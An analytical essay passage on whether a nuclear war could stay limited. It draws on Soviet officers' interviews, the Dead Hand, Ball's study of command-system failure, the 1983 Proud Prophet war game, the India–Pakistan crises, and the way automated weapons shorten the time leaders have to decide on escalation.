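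An exercise in 1972 probably strengthened the politicians' aversion. Officers told Brezhnev that a simulated American first strike had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industry. They then gave him a real button to order retaliation, which would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich, who was standing nearby, remembered that Brezhnev turned pale, that his hand trembled, and that he asked Grechko more than once, "this is definitely an exercise?" According to Danilevich, political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise up to 1990.

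Launch under attack is safer than preemption in one respect, because it requires evidence that enemy missiles are already in the air, but it does little to keep a war limited. The Voroshilov lecturers expected the warning system to alert the High Command within three to four minutes, so that leaders could respond before the missiles landed. Leaders would have to judge the size and purpose of the attack from radar and satellite data. Danilevich put the flight time of the Pershing II, an American missile deployed to West Germany in 1983, at only six minutes. If warning still took as long as the lecturers had assumed, Soviet leaders would have had two or three minutes to respond.

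The military never fully trusted retaliation. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a senior official in missile development, calculated that after a full-scale American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. The Strategic Rocket Forces' own institute put the figure at 10 per cent. Danilevich said the Soviet Union gave up strategic preemption around 1980, but the missile designer Viktor Surikov said the General Staff never really accepted absorbing an attack before responding. Hines concludes that leaders would not have ruled out preemption in a severe crisis.

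In Europe, preemption remained part of the plan. Gelii Batenin, a general who worked for the future chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, said that Soviet forces would want to strike first if they detected NATO preparing to launch. He was confident they would know, because they expected to see crews fitting warheads to missiles and they listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications. When Hines asked what would happen if NATO were clearly preparing only about ten weapons, Batenin doubted that Soviet commanders would hold back in proportion, since striking in time at all would be hard enough. The alert that was to precede a limited American strike is the kind of preparation Batenin and his colleagues were watching for.

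### The Dead Hand

Soviet engineers tried to make retaliation certain. They began with command missiles, which carried radio transmitters. Each stood in a heavily hardened silo near a group of ordinary missiles. Once launched, it would rise into near space and broadcast a launch order to its group, even if normal communications had failed. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defence for the party's Central Committee, told Hines that these missiles were operational by the mid- to late 1970s.

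The Dead Hand was an automatic trigger for the command missiles. The mechanism Kataev described left no role even for local commanders, although most Western writers identify the Dead Hand with Perimeter. During a crisis, leaders who expected to die would first unblock the system. Sensors would then monitor for the light, ground shock, radiation or change in air density that a nuclear explosion causes. If they detected an attack, the system would launch the command missiles, which would launch the rest.

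The witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union deployed the automatic trigger. Kataev and Korobushin said it did and that the system was still in service in the early 1990s. Surikov, who said he had helped design the trigger, claimed that Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. Danilevich said work had stopped because the idea was too dangerous and unreliable. Hines thought the command missiles very probably entered service and the automatic trigger reached at least the design stage, but he could not establish that the trigger was ever fully active.

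A system of this kind should make a leader more willing to wait, because killing him would no longer prevent retaliation. It should also discourage an enemy from trying to kill him, but only if the enemy knows about the system, and Soviet officials kept it secret. Once someone had unblocked the trigger, however, no person would decide how to answer a small attack. By Kataev's description, a few warheads near a command missile might have triggered the launch of a whole group of Soviet missiles, and nothing in his account suggests that the sensors could tell a limited strike from the start of a general one.

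### Secret planning for limited strikes

Danilevich said that for most of the 1970s his colleagues dismissed Western theories of controlled escalation as either deception or the work of academics out of touch with reality. Grechko rejected every version of limited nuclear use. Geography was part of the reason. A limited war would probably take place in Europe, including the European part of the Soviet Union, while American territory stayed out of range. To Moscow, the boundary that Washington considered natural seemed designed to protect Americans.

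Soviet estimates of damage gave planners another reason for doubt. Tsygichko described models from the early 1970s in which using only 2 per cent of the available weapons stopped all military operations for two days while the surviving commanders took stock. Using 20 to 25 per cent of the nuclear weapons in Europe would destroy whole army groups and cause an ecological disaster. Soviet scientists, relying partly on tests on dogs, thought that about 7 pounds per square inch of excess pressure would kill a person, while American scientists put the figure at 40. The same strike would therefore have looked deadlier in a Soviet estimate than in an American one, which is a problem for any limit based on the size of an attack.

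After 1976 the General Staff began to plan for limited nuclear strikes anyway. It had previously divided a major war into a massive nuclear exchange and the land operations that followed. The new scheme had four periods: conventional fighting, limited nuclear strikes, full-scale nuclear exchanges and a concluding period. Planners expected the period of limited strikes to last several days at most.

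From 1978 Soviet planners debated how to answer a small American attack in Europe. If the United States made 20 strikes, Soviet forces might reply with 15, or with 30. They preferred to reply with an equal number against similar targets, mainly military ones. Danilevich said that diplomats would meanwhile try to stop the escalation. Dornan and colleagues expected Moscow to face much the same choices. One Soviet plan called for six missiles against Europe and two against the continental United States, so that Americans could not treat the war as somebody else's. The planners considered this a balanced reply, but on Kahn's ladder it crosses the "central sanctuary" threshold. Danilevich admitted that the officers closest to the planning had "no idea whether we could really do it".

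The Soviet Union had the equipment for selective nuclear strikes, but its leaders never decided to adopt them. General Makhmut Gareev, who was responsible for training and doctrine, said that in the early 1970s the country had replaced a command system that could order only a massive launch with one that could fire missiles from individual sites. Kataev said that party and military leaders discussed selective strikes at several high-level meetings but never accepted them, even for use on the battlefield. Korobushin denied that the Strategic Rocket Forces had planned or practised them.

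Officers also disagreed about whether it was wise to plan for limits. Batenin said Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, opposed the idea because it would make NATO more willing to use nuclear weapons. Ogarkov believed that limited use would almost certainly become massive use. Akhromeev, his deputy, was more willing to consider selected strikes. American critics such as William Foster had raised the same objection as Ogarkov to their own government's policy.

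Kataev repeated the official position that a strike would bring a full response. Hines then pressed him on what Brezhnev and his four closest colleagues on defence would actually have done if three American missiles had hit isolated military targets in Siberia and the Soviet Far East. Kataev stood up, struggled for some time, and said, "I just don't know." Danilevich suspected that in a real war the leaders would have paused to ask, "do we need to do it? Are we able to do it?" Massive retaliation was no more certain than restraint, despite the plans for each. Tsygichko said that the General Staff had no plan for a massive response to a limited NATO strike on one of Moscow's allies.

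Soviet officials concealed this uncertainty because they wanted Washington to believe that the use of even one nuclear weapon would bring a full response. The threat may have helped prevent a war, but it would have made one harder to stop. One of Costlow's conditions for a limited war is that each side senses the other might accept limits, and Soviet officials were trying to convince the Americans that they would not. In 1983 Skaggs, who relied on open Soviet writings, found no sign of a Soviet concept of controlled nuclear war, although the General Staff had been discussing one for several years.

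### The limit that Soviet planners preferred

Soviet officers had more confidence in the line between conventional and nuclear war than in any limit within nuclear war. Danilevich said that in the early 1970s they expected the conventional phase of a European war to last hours or days. By 1977 the estimate was five or six days, and by 1979 they thought the whole first offensive, into France, might remain conventional. In 1980–81 they began to think an entire war could. Their reasoning resembled Kahn's and Schelling's, but they also had a self-interested reason, because the Soviet Union and its allies had the larger conventional forces and expected to win a conventional war.

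The Soviet plan for keeping a war conventional could itself have provoked NATO to use nuclear weapons. Soviet forces were to advance so fast that they would capture most of NATO's battlefield nuclear weapons in the first few days, before NATO governments could agree to use them. Aircraft and conventional missiles would attack nuclear stores, airfields and command posts. NATO commanders would have seen their nuclear forces captured or destroyed without knowing whether the enemy meant to stop there. The Soviet General Staff expected that defeat might drive NATO to use nuclear weapons, and hoped that the new Soviet SS-20 missiles, which could reach all of Europe, would deter it.

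Soviet practice was more cautious on one point. Korobushin said that if NATO forces were about to overrun Soviet missile silos or battlefield nuclear weapons, standing procedure called for destroying the weapons instead of firing them. If he was right, commanders who feared they must use their weapons or lose them had another option, at least when the threat came from ground troops. An incoming missile would have left far less time to destroy the weapons.

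### How reliable the evidence is

Hines's witnesses were recalling events up to three decades old, and they had reasons to shape the story. Their side had just lost the Cold War, and a retired general would rather be remembered as a cautious professional than as a man who planned to start a nuclear war. Akhromeev also had reason to be careful because he was still Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser when he told Hines in 1991 that the Soviet Union had never intended to use nuclear weapons first.

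The records vary in quality as well. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon-sponsored report by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull that uses the same interviews, explains that many witnesses disliked tape recorders, so some accounts rest on notes or on the interviewer's memory. The interviewers went back to the most knowledgeable witnesses several times. They tried to see people alone so that witnesses would not influence one another, but another Soviet general was present in December 1990 when Danilevich described the changing expectations about conventional war.

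Danilevich's testimony is not entirely consistent. In that 1990 interview he said the strategic plan that existed by 1972 did not envisage a nuclear offensive. In 1992 he said on tape that after the 1972 exercise planners prepared a first strike because whoever struck first would win. The witnesses also remember 1983 differently. Akhromeev said that nobody had considered war imminent, and Danilevich recalled great tension but no war scare. Batenin, however, could remember no period so tense since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

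Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, warn of selective memory but regard the interviews as an important source. They add testimony from other former officials that Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, forbade any discussion of preemption and opposed even launch on warning. Their testimony supports the claim that civilian leaders were more cautious than Grechko, but it also relies on memory.

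East German military archives provide a partial check on Batenin's account of preemption in Europe. They show that Soviet-led exercises often included early nuclear strikes, and the German defence ministry took this as evidence of a readiness to use nuclear weapons to break through NATO's defences. The historian Beatrice Heuser examined the same material and found that the exercises always assumed NATO would prepare to use nuclear weapons first, which agrees with Batenin's account. The archives cannot show what leaders in Moscow would have decided, because exercises with East German forces dealt mostly with the battlefield.

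The testimony is therefore more credible where it doesn't flatter the speakers, as in the admissions that Soviet forces would have preempted in Europe and that few missiles would have survived an American attack. Assurances that Moscow would never have fired first are harder to believe because they serve the speakers' reputations and can't be tested.

Other analysts had already questioned the view that the Soviet Union could fight only a total nuclear war. In *Shifts in Soviet Views on the Proper Focus of Military Development*, McConnell (1985) argued that Soviet doctrine had shifted since the early 1960s. He described as widespread the Western belief that it had hardly changed and included no limited nuclear options. His notes also show why published Soviet writing is a poor guide to Soviet beliefs. In 1963 the Soviet military theorist K. Bochkarev wrote that a nuclear war would threaten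 the existence of mankind, but the passage was missing from the second edition of his book, which went to press in December 1965.

Warner's RAND study *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War* (1989) found Soviet interest in restricting nuclear use for both military and political reasons. Warner agreed that Soviet strategists rejected the idea of a highly limited nuclear war and still leaned towards preemption, especially in Europe. But he judged that their weapons, and Moscow's tight control over the first release of them, would have let them fight under a wide range of self-imposed limits. Hines's interviews largely support this judgment, but they also show that Soviet leaders had never agreed to fight within such limits, so the ability to do so is weak evidence that limits would have held.

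### Why one side's doubt matters

Doubt that limits will hold can turn a limited war into a larger one even if neither side wants that. Suppose each side has fired a few nuclear weapons, and one government must choose between holding back and launching a full attack. Let *q* be the government's estimate of the chance that the war stays limited if it holds back. Let *L* be its losses in a limited war, *F* its losses if it launches the full attack first, and *H* its losses if it holds back and the enemy strikes it heavily. *L* is the smallest of the three and *H* the largest.

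The expected loss from holding back is *qL* + (1 − *q*)*H*. This is less than *F* only if

*q* > (*H* − *F*) / (*H* − *L*).

Suppose *L* is 10 and *H* is 100, in any unit of loss. The minimum *q* then depends on how much damage a first strike would prevent.

| Loss after striking first (*F*) | Minimum chance of limits holding (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0.44 |
| 80 | 0.22 |
| 95 | 0.06 |

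In the second row, if American leaders put the chance of limits holding at 70 per cent and Soviet leaders put it at 30 per cent, the Americans would hold back and the Soviets would attack. The American estimate would be badly wrong because it depended on Soviet restraint. If the Americans had known the Soviet estimate, they would have had to lower their own, perhaps far enough to strike first.

Survivable forces change the result. They protect a country mainly by raising the enemy's *F*. If the country keeps many of its weapons in submarines or strong silos, a first strike cannot destroy them, and the enemy will suffer almost as much as if it had waited. The enemy's *F* then approaches *H*, and even a pessimist has reason to hold back. Accurate missiles that threaten the other side's silos lower *F* for the side that owns them.

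This helps explain how Soviet leaders could doubt that limits would hold and still move away from preemption. Danilevich said that by the 1980s a first strike might destroy as much as 80 per cent of the American arsenal, but that even a tenth of that arsenal would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a state. The casualty estimates of the early 1970s suggest something similar. The Soviet death toll in the 1972 exercise, which assumed an American first strike, was close to the American estimate for a war that Moscow began. The two figures come from different models and cannot be compared precisely, but neither suggests that striking first would have saved many Soviet lives. If *F* was as high as 95, a Soviet leader who saw only a one-in-ten chance of keeping the war limited would still have done better to wait.

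The model is too simple to predict what a government would do. It treats *q* as fixed, although each side's behaviour affects it. An alert lowers it, and a clear halt in the firing may raise it. The model also ignores the chance that a warning is false, in which case a leader who strikes first starts the large war he feared. And it counts only a country's own losses. A general who expects only 2 per cent of his missiles to survive an attack may want to fire early so that he can retaliate at all, even if this saves nobody at home. Launch under attack would let him retaliate without guessing the enemy's plans, but it leaves him only minutes to decide and depends on the warning system being right.

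The model also begins after the first nuclear weapons have exploded. Before that point, a low *q* is a reason not to use any nuclear weapons. Schlesinger made this argument to Hines in 1991, saying that even if Soviet leaders refused to believe a nuclear war could stay limited, American limited options would still deter them, because they would expect the first small strike to lead to all-out war.

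## What war games, command studies and real wars showed about limits

American and Soviet estimates of whether limits would hold were guesses, since no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war. The closest evidence comes from technical studies of command systems, war games with officials among the players, and conventional wars between nuclear-armed states. The technical studies and the best-known game support those who doubted that limits would hold. The wars show that leaders can hold back under pressure, but in each one both sides stopped before using nuclear weapons.

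### How a command system fails

The Australian strategist Desmond Ball published *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* in 1981, a year after PD-59 required American planners to prepare for a long and selective nuclear war. Ball thought control would break down early. Lin (1983) posted a condensed version of the paper to an arms-control mailing list under the same title.

Ball compared what different strategies need from the command system. For massive retaliation, the system has to survive only long enough to send one order. A controlled war needs a system that keeps working for a long time, reports what is happening, carries messages both ways between the president and his commanders, and allows communication with the enemy. The same damage can therefore leave a country able to fire its weapons but unable to direct them or negotiate a halt. The United States had built its system piecemeal as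 doctrine changed, and Ball found weaknesses in every part.

| Part of the American system | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Four command centres on the ground | At least as vulnerable as missile silos; they also held the only American terminals of the hot line to Moscow |
| Airborne command posts | Little room for staff and equipment; they depend on runways and depots that an enemy can destroy |
| Satellites | Sensitive sensors that an enemy can overload; few ground stations, all unprotected; a Soviet weapon could reach those in low orbit |
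| Radio links | Nuclear explosions black out high-frequency radio; low-frequency radio needs large, fragile antennas |
| Cables and microwave towers | Explosions at ground level cut buried cables; saboteurs can attack the towers |
| Electronics | A nuclear explosion gives off an electromagnetic pulse, which can send damaging currents through cables, antennas and aircraft |

Some of these weaknesses were hard to measure. In 1975, burning natural gas temporarily blinded two American satellites without any enemy action. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere prevented a full-scale test of the electromagnetic pulse, so nobody knew how much equipment would survive a pulse.

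The weaknesses imply a rough order of failure. High-frequency radio and unprotected electronics would fail first, as the weapons exploded, possibly even if Moscow had aimed at other targets. Leaders used high-frequency radio for conversation, so they would lose that means of talking just as urgent messages flooded the remaining channels. Command centres and satellite ground stations would fail next, when warheads reached them. The airborne posts would last longer but would eventually have to land, perhaps with no runway left.

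Ball expected a deliberate attack on the command system, because Soviet doctrine had always emphasised such strikes. He estimated that 2 per cent of Soviet warheads could leave the system unable to manage a coordinated and measured response. The strikes would hit the ground command posts, the bases that supported the airborne ones, and the satellite control stations, and a few explosions at high altitude would disrupt radio and electronics. American planners intended to spare the Soviet high command, but Moscow had not promised to spare theirs. An attack on Washington would also destroy the hot line when both sides most needed it.

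Partial damage could also defeat the purpose of a limited strike. If a bomber group could not carry out its mission, or a submarine received its orders too late, the attack would differ from the one the president had ordered, and the enemy could judge his intentions only by the weapons that landed.

Ball also described pressures that better equipment would not remove. A nuclear strike would probably follow heavy conventional losses. The public might demand revenge or recoil from the deaths, and military commanders might quietly obstruct orders they disliked. Leaders who expected to lose contact with their weapons would have a reason to use them first, even if the weapons themselves were safe.

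Ball thought that the United States would still be able to retaliate, and that a few explosions would not bring down the whole system. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, which published his paper, had already judged that leaders were unlikely to have enough information for full control beyond "50 to 100 nuclear detonations", as quoted in a 1980 newspaper report, *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*. That limit would allow a strike on a handful of airfields, but not much bargaining afterwards. The exchange that Soviet planners debated, 20 American strikes answered by 15 or 30, would total between 35 and 50 explosions, and a second would probably pass the point at which the institute expected leaders to start losing control.

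### Bracken, Blair and the defenders' replies

Officials had long considered command and control too sensitive to discuss in public. By January 1985, when the physicist and future defense secretary Ashton Carter surveyed the subject in Scientific American, it was being discussed publicly in what Carter (1985) called "lurid detail". Some analysts thought a Soviet attack could "decapitate" the American command so thoroughly that the country could not retaliate at all, a stronger claim than Ball's and harder to defend.

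Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) describes how a crisis could escalate before the first explosion. Each superpower had connected its warning sensors closely to its own forces and watched the other's forces for signs of preparation. An alert on one side could therefore set off an alert on the other, which would seem to confirm the first side's fear. This is a problem for the American method, whose first step was to put the rest of the nuclear force on alert.

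Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in a 2003 essay that Costlow quotes that both superpowers "would quickly lose control over their nuclear arsenals in wartime", and that this made any theory of bargaining during the war "totally academic".

Costlow answers Ball by arguing that fear would push leaders to stop, but he assumes that their command systems still work and deliberately leaves the survival of those systems outside his study. He therefore answers Ball's point about political pressure but not the one about equipment, because a frightened president who wants to stop still needs a way to tell his own forces and the enemy.

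The Reagan administration responded to the equipment problem in October 1981 by making better command and communications the first priority of its programme to modernise nuclear forces. Ball doubted that such improvements would be enough, because antennas have to be large, aircraft have to land, and an attacker can add a few warheads more cheaply than a defender can protect the whole network. More durable communications would still allow control to survive more explosions, which is worthwhile if leaders want to stop the fighting early.

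The best reply to Blair is Wohlstetter's point that Soviet leaders would keep tight control of their weapons. A missile crew that loses contact with its commanders may do nothing, especially if it lacks the authority or the codes to launch. But governments that fear decapitation have a reason to delegate launch authority in advance or to build something like the Dead Hand, and either step makes losing contact with the capital dangerous.

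These weaknesses outlasted the Soviet Union. In a paper on nuclear command systems, Press (2020) sees more danger now in other countries' systems than in the American one. A government that fears for its command system may protect its arsenal in ways that make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Bracken (2024) adds that the American military plans to attack enemy communications in a war but does not account for the escalation that could follow. He also warns of attacks that damage communications as a side effect.

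### Jervis on what nuclear weapons had changed

In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that American planners were treating nuclear weapons too much like conventional ones. In a conventional war, the side with better forces can protect itself by winning battles. Once both sides can destroy each other whatever happens on the battlefield, an advantage at one level of escalation no longer offers that protection, and the outcome depends on how much risk each side will accept.

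Jervis gave the example of a state that would not choose all-out war but might take a step with a 10 per cent chance of causing one. Let *p* be that chance, *W* the state's losses in an all-out war, and *V* what it would lose by giving way. Leaving other costs aside, the state should take the step if

*pW* < *V*.

If *W* is 100 and *p* is 0.1, the expected loss is 10. A government defending something worth 15 would accept the risk, while an aggressor with 5 at stake would not. On this view, escalation dominance was expensive and addressed the wrong problem, because better forces at the next rung would change neither decision unless they reduced *W* or *p*.

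Gray and Payne had in effect proposed to reduce *W*, but a president who expected the 20 million American casualties they estimated would still have had strong reason to avoid the war.

Costlow, by contrast, cites Jervis in support of the claim that a nuclear war *could* stay limited. Jervis was perhaps the least confident of the leading scholars that a nuclear war could be controlled, but he accepted that a leader might rationally try limited force. No clear line marks the step that would certainly bring total war, so a small strike is not the same as suicide, and a threat to make one has some credibility. This supports Costlow's claim but is less reassuring about a long war, because the risks accumulate. If each step carries an independent 10 per cent chance of all-out war, seven steps are slightly more likely than not to produce it.

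### Proud Prophet

In 1983 the Pentagon tested its war plans in a top-secret game called Proud Prophet. Frank Jones, a fellow of the US Army War College, has reconstructed it from the surviving accounts. According to Jones (2026), Thomas Schelling proposed the game and led the control team, which acted as umpire. Play began on 13 June and ran around the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere took part.

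The Blue team followed NATO doctrine and a modified version of the real American nuclear war plan. Red, made up mainly of Defense Department staff and intelligence analysts, followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final decisions for Blue. A retired general and Phillip Karber, an adviser to Weinberger who helped design the game, spoke on their behalf.

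The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet and allied forces then invaded, used chemical weapons on NATO air bases and began to break through in the north. Weinberger ordered the use of a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet side responded in kind to try to stop NATO reinforcements.

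The front then stabilised, and under the theory of limited war the two sides should have paused and offered terms. Instead they used longer-range nuclear weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across western and central Europe. They then used strategic weapons against military targets, which also damaged nearby cities. Both sides explained their actions over a hot line throughout, but neither believed the other. With western Europe and Poland in ruins, Weinberger took the last step in NATO's doctrine and ordered a general nuclear attack, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

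The war in Proud Prophet escalated even though the hot line worked, whereas Ball's argument was about communications that fail. According to the official report on the game, signals that one side thought "simple and clear" were hard for the other to understand.

The published accounts disagree on how the war became total. Jones describes the steps above, but he also reports Karber's remark that the Soviet side answered limited strikes with massive retaliation. The American Spectator's *The Forgotten Art of Thinking About the Bomb*, a review of a book by Bracken, gives a shorter version in which the Soviets answered a limited American strike with a massive one, and the Americans then responded massively. Jones also writes, inconsistently, that the European part of the Soviet Union was untouched before the final attack, but that earlier strikes hit Baltiysk and near Kaliningrad, which were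 both in it.

The lesson of the game depends on which account is right. If Red answered a few shells with everything it had, the players were acting out the Soviet Union's public threats, which Danilevich's later testimony suggests were exaggerated. If the step-by-step version is right, Red began much as Danilevich said his colleagues would have preferred, with a similar reply against military targets, and the war became total because an American defense secretary followed American doctrine to its end. That would be worse for supporters of limited options, who could no longer blame the failure on Soviet inflexibility.

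The evidence is too thin to settle the matter. The Pentagon has declassified the official report but redacted much of it, including the findings. Jones relies on Bracken, who chronicled the game, on a magazine article, and on an interview Karber gave nearly 40 years later. This was a single game, and Americans played the Soviet side. Bracken reports that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards rejected launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons, which shows that the result impressed them but not that it was typical.

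*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines declassified records of Cold War games played by senior American officials. The players decided against nuclear attacks, partly because they feared retaliation and partly because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. This evidence supports the view that leaders are reluctant to start using nuclear weapons, but it reveals little about whether they could stop once they had started.

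The National Security Archive (2016) published the scenario for NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, in which a limited nuclear attack failed to stop the enemy and commanders went on to a larger one. NATO's exercise planners scripted that outcome, so it shows what they thought plausible enough to rehearse. Bracken argues, in an excerpt on the website of his publisher Macmillan, that free play is valuable because it uncovers dynamics nobody had thought of before. Proud Prophet did this by showing that limits could fail even between two sides that were talking to each other, though a single game cannot show how often they would.

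### Three wars that stayed limited

In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and a larger battle followed within two weeks. Fighting broke out on another part of the border in August, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites. Both governments still kept the fighting to the border.

They had months to do it, and they needed the time because they communicated badly. When Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, tried to telephone Beijing in March, a Chinese operator reportedly refused to connect him. He did not meet his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, until September, when they agreed at Beijing's airport to open talks. The restraint was also less secure than the small scale of the fighting suggests. In a talk titled *The Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2012) said he had tracked down one of the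 generals who put China's nuclear forces on alert that year, ready to fire at the Soviet Union.

India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. In early May, Indian forces discovered intruders, many of them Pakistani soldiers, on heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India used its air force to help retake the heights but forbade pilots to cross the line, although this made their attacks harder and more dangerous. Pakistan claimed the fighters were local militants, which made it easier to avoid a wider war over their defeat.

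The Line of Control worked as Schelling would have expected, because it was already on the map and each side could tell when the other had crossed it. Pakistan had broken the limit by sending men across, and India restored it by stopping at the line. Diplomacy also had time to work. Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, agreed to a withdrawal after meeting President Clinton in Washington on 4 July, about two months after the intruders were discovered. The fighting ended later that month.

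In May 2025 India and Pakistan observed fewer limits and had less time. IGCC's *The India-Pakistan Crisis Reveals Shifting Geopolitical Realities* dates the start of the crisis to an attack in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India struck Pakistan on 7 May, and the two sides accepted a ceasefire on 10 May. India at first said it had struck militant sites and avoided military ones, but by the last day it was hitting Pakistani air bases.

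The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) concludes that the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan crossed earlier thresholds in its geographic reach, the weapons used and the damage done. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* lists drones, cyberattacks and naval manoeuvres alongside airstrikes. Neither side used nuclear weapons or launched a ground invasion. But the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* judges that the limits "were no longer geographic". The Line of Control, which had kept Indian pilots back in 1999, no longer restrained them.

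Outside pressure helped end the fighting, and the United States led the diplomacy. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) also attributes past de-escalation between the two countries to "mutual confidence" that neither will force the other to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation. A shared fear of nuclear war sustains that confidence.

The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* notes that both governments believe their crises will not go nuclear. It connects India's growing willingness to use conventional force with the stability–instability paradox, in which smaller wars look safer to start when each side feels sure that neither will use nuclear weapons. The belief that helps the two governments stop may therefore also encourage them to go further each time.

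### Why these wars do not test a nuclear limit

In all three wars, leaders kept to the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. After a first nuclear strike, that line is gone. As in Schelling's gas example, the two sides must then settle, without talking, on some number, size or location of further explosions.

Conditions in a nuclear war would also be worse than in these wars. No nuclear explosion had damaged the radios, satellites and command posts on which these governments relied, so the wars are not evidence for or against Ball's argument. Their leaders had days or months to decide, while a leader facing incoming missiles might have minutes. The 2025 fighting lasted four days, and NATO's players in Proud Prophet needed at least that long to identify the source of the first attack.

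The wars also give little reason to favor one camp over the other, because doubters could have predicted the same result. The Soviet officers who expected limited nuclear use to escalate, for example, also came to think that a war in Europe might stay conventional.

Three successes are also not much evidence, even about conventional limits. If each such war had a 30 per cent chance of going nuclear, all three would still stay conventional about a third of the time. The lessons also may not transfer from one rivalry to another. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) cautions that theories built on the American–Soviet rivalry apply only partly where arsenals and doctrines are unequal, and the same caution applies to using South Asian restraint as a guide to a war between superpowers.

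Nuclear weapons have been used in war only against Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and Japan surrendered shortly afterward. But Japan had no nuclear weapons, so its leaders never had to decide whether to retaliate with them, the decision on which a limited nuclear war depends.

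## How faster decisions undermine the ladder

Kahn's escalation ladder is based on the assumption that leaders will have time to choose their steps. They had that time even in the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. Automated forces could take as many steps in a few minutes, and the conflict might then reach a high rung without leaders having decided to escalate.

### What a rung needs

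An act of war works as a rung on the escalation ladder only under four conditions. It must be distinct from what came before, and the opponent must notice it. The opponent must also believe that somebody decided on it, because an act that nobody chose reveals little about what the other side will do next. Finally, the opponent needs time to choose a reply. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, adds that rivals in a crisis need continuous feedback about each other's intentions and where each thinks it stands on the ladder.

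As the decision cycle shortens, governments first lose the time to reply. If the enemy's next move arrives before a government has met to discuss the last one, the government is no longer replying to any particular move. Soon afterwards, individual acts become hard to tell apart. A blockade followed a week later by an air strike is two steps, but a president would see fifty exchanges of fire in ten minutes as a single battle.

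Noticing an attack is less of a problem, since sensors and software register it faster than any staff officer could. But the people who have to interpret the moves would learn of several at once.

Even during the Cold War, states could not reliably tell who had decided on a military action. According to Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, an American base in California test-fired an intercontinental missile during the Cuban Missile Crisis because officers followed existing procedures without asking whether they still made sense. An automated weapon always acts on standing instructions, so an opponent who sees a ship open fire cannot tell whether a president ordered it that morning or an engineer programmed the system to allow it two years earlier.

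A program also lacks the fear of the opponent's reaction that Kahn considered the main restraint on escalation. Its designers can write caution into its rules, but they must do so before they know what the crisis will be about.

### From days to seconds

| Event | Time available |
|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, from Kennedy's first briefing to the Soviet decision to withdraw | 13 days |
| Flight of an intercontinental missile between the superpowers | About 30 minutes |
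| Flight of a Pershing II from West Germany | About 10 minutes (Danilevich said six) |
| Automated defence of a warship against an incoming missile | Seconds |

On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy leaned towards bombing the missile sites, but on the seventh he announced a naval blockade instead. He might well have bombed the sites if he'd had only half an hour to decide.

Short deadlines are therefore much older than modern AI, but in the Cold War they came mainly near the top of the ladder, once one side had launched a nuclear missile. Lower down, events moved at the pace of ships and armies. AI could speed up events on the lower rungs, where leaders used to have time to think before they reached the nuclear threshold.

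Machine control of combat is still limited. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2025 that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s but have seldom used their automatic modes in combat. Scharre expects machine control to expand over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones face each other along a whole front. People would then be able to adjust only the swarms' general instructions, like a coach on the sidelines.

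Chinese writers call the point at which combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call the result "hyperwar". CNAS, a Washington think tank, warned in 2021 that commanders might then lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end a war.

Armed forces might accept this risk because they fear being slower than the enemy. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly. Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but says he does not know how anyone would put it into practice.

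Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, applies the argument to a confrontation between the United States and Russia. He writes that once military action moves faster than political decisions, leaders lose most of the time they need to exchange signals and look for a way out. A government that expects to lose a fight at machine speed also has a reason to strike first in a crisis, or to escalate early in a war, possibly as far as nuclear use.

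### Three hundred moves

Suppose that two automated systems answer each other's attacks, so that one of them makes a move every two seconds. Commanders on both sides need ten minutes to find out what is happening and agree on an order. If *R* is the time for human review and *s* the interval between moves, the number of moves before the first human judgement is

*R* / *s* = 600 / 2 = 300.

Commanders could not keep up by reviewing moves faster. If a move came every two seconds, even a one-minute review would end 30 moves later, and judging each move separately would leave two seconds per decision.

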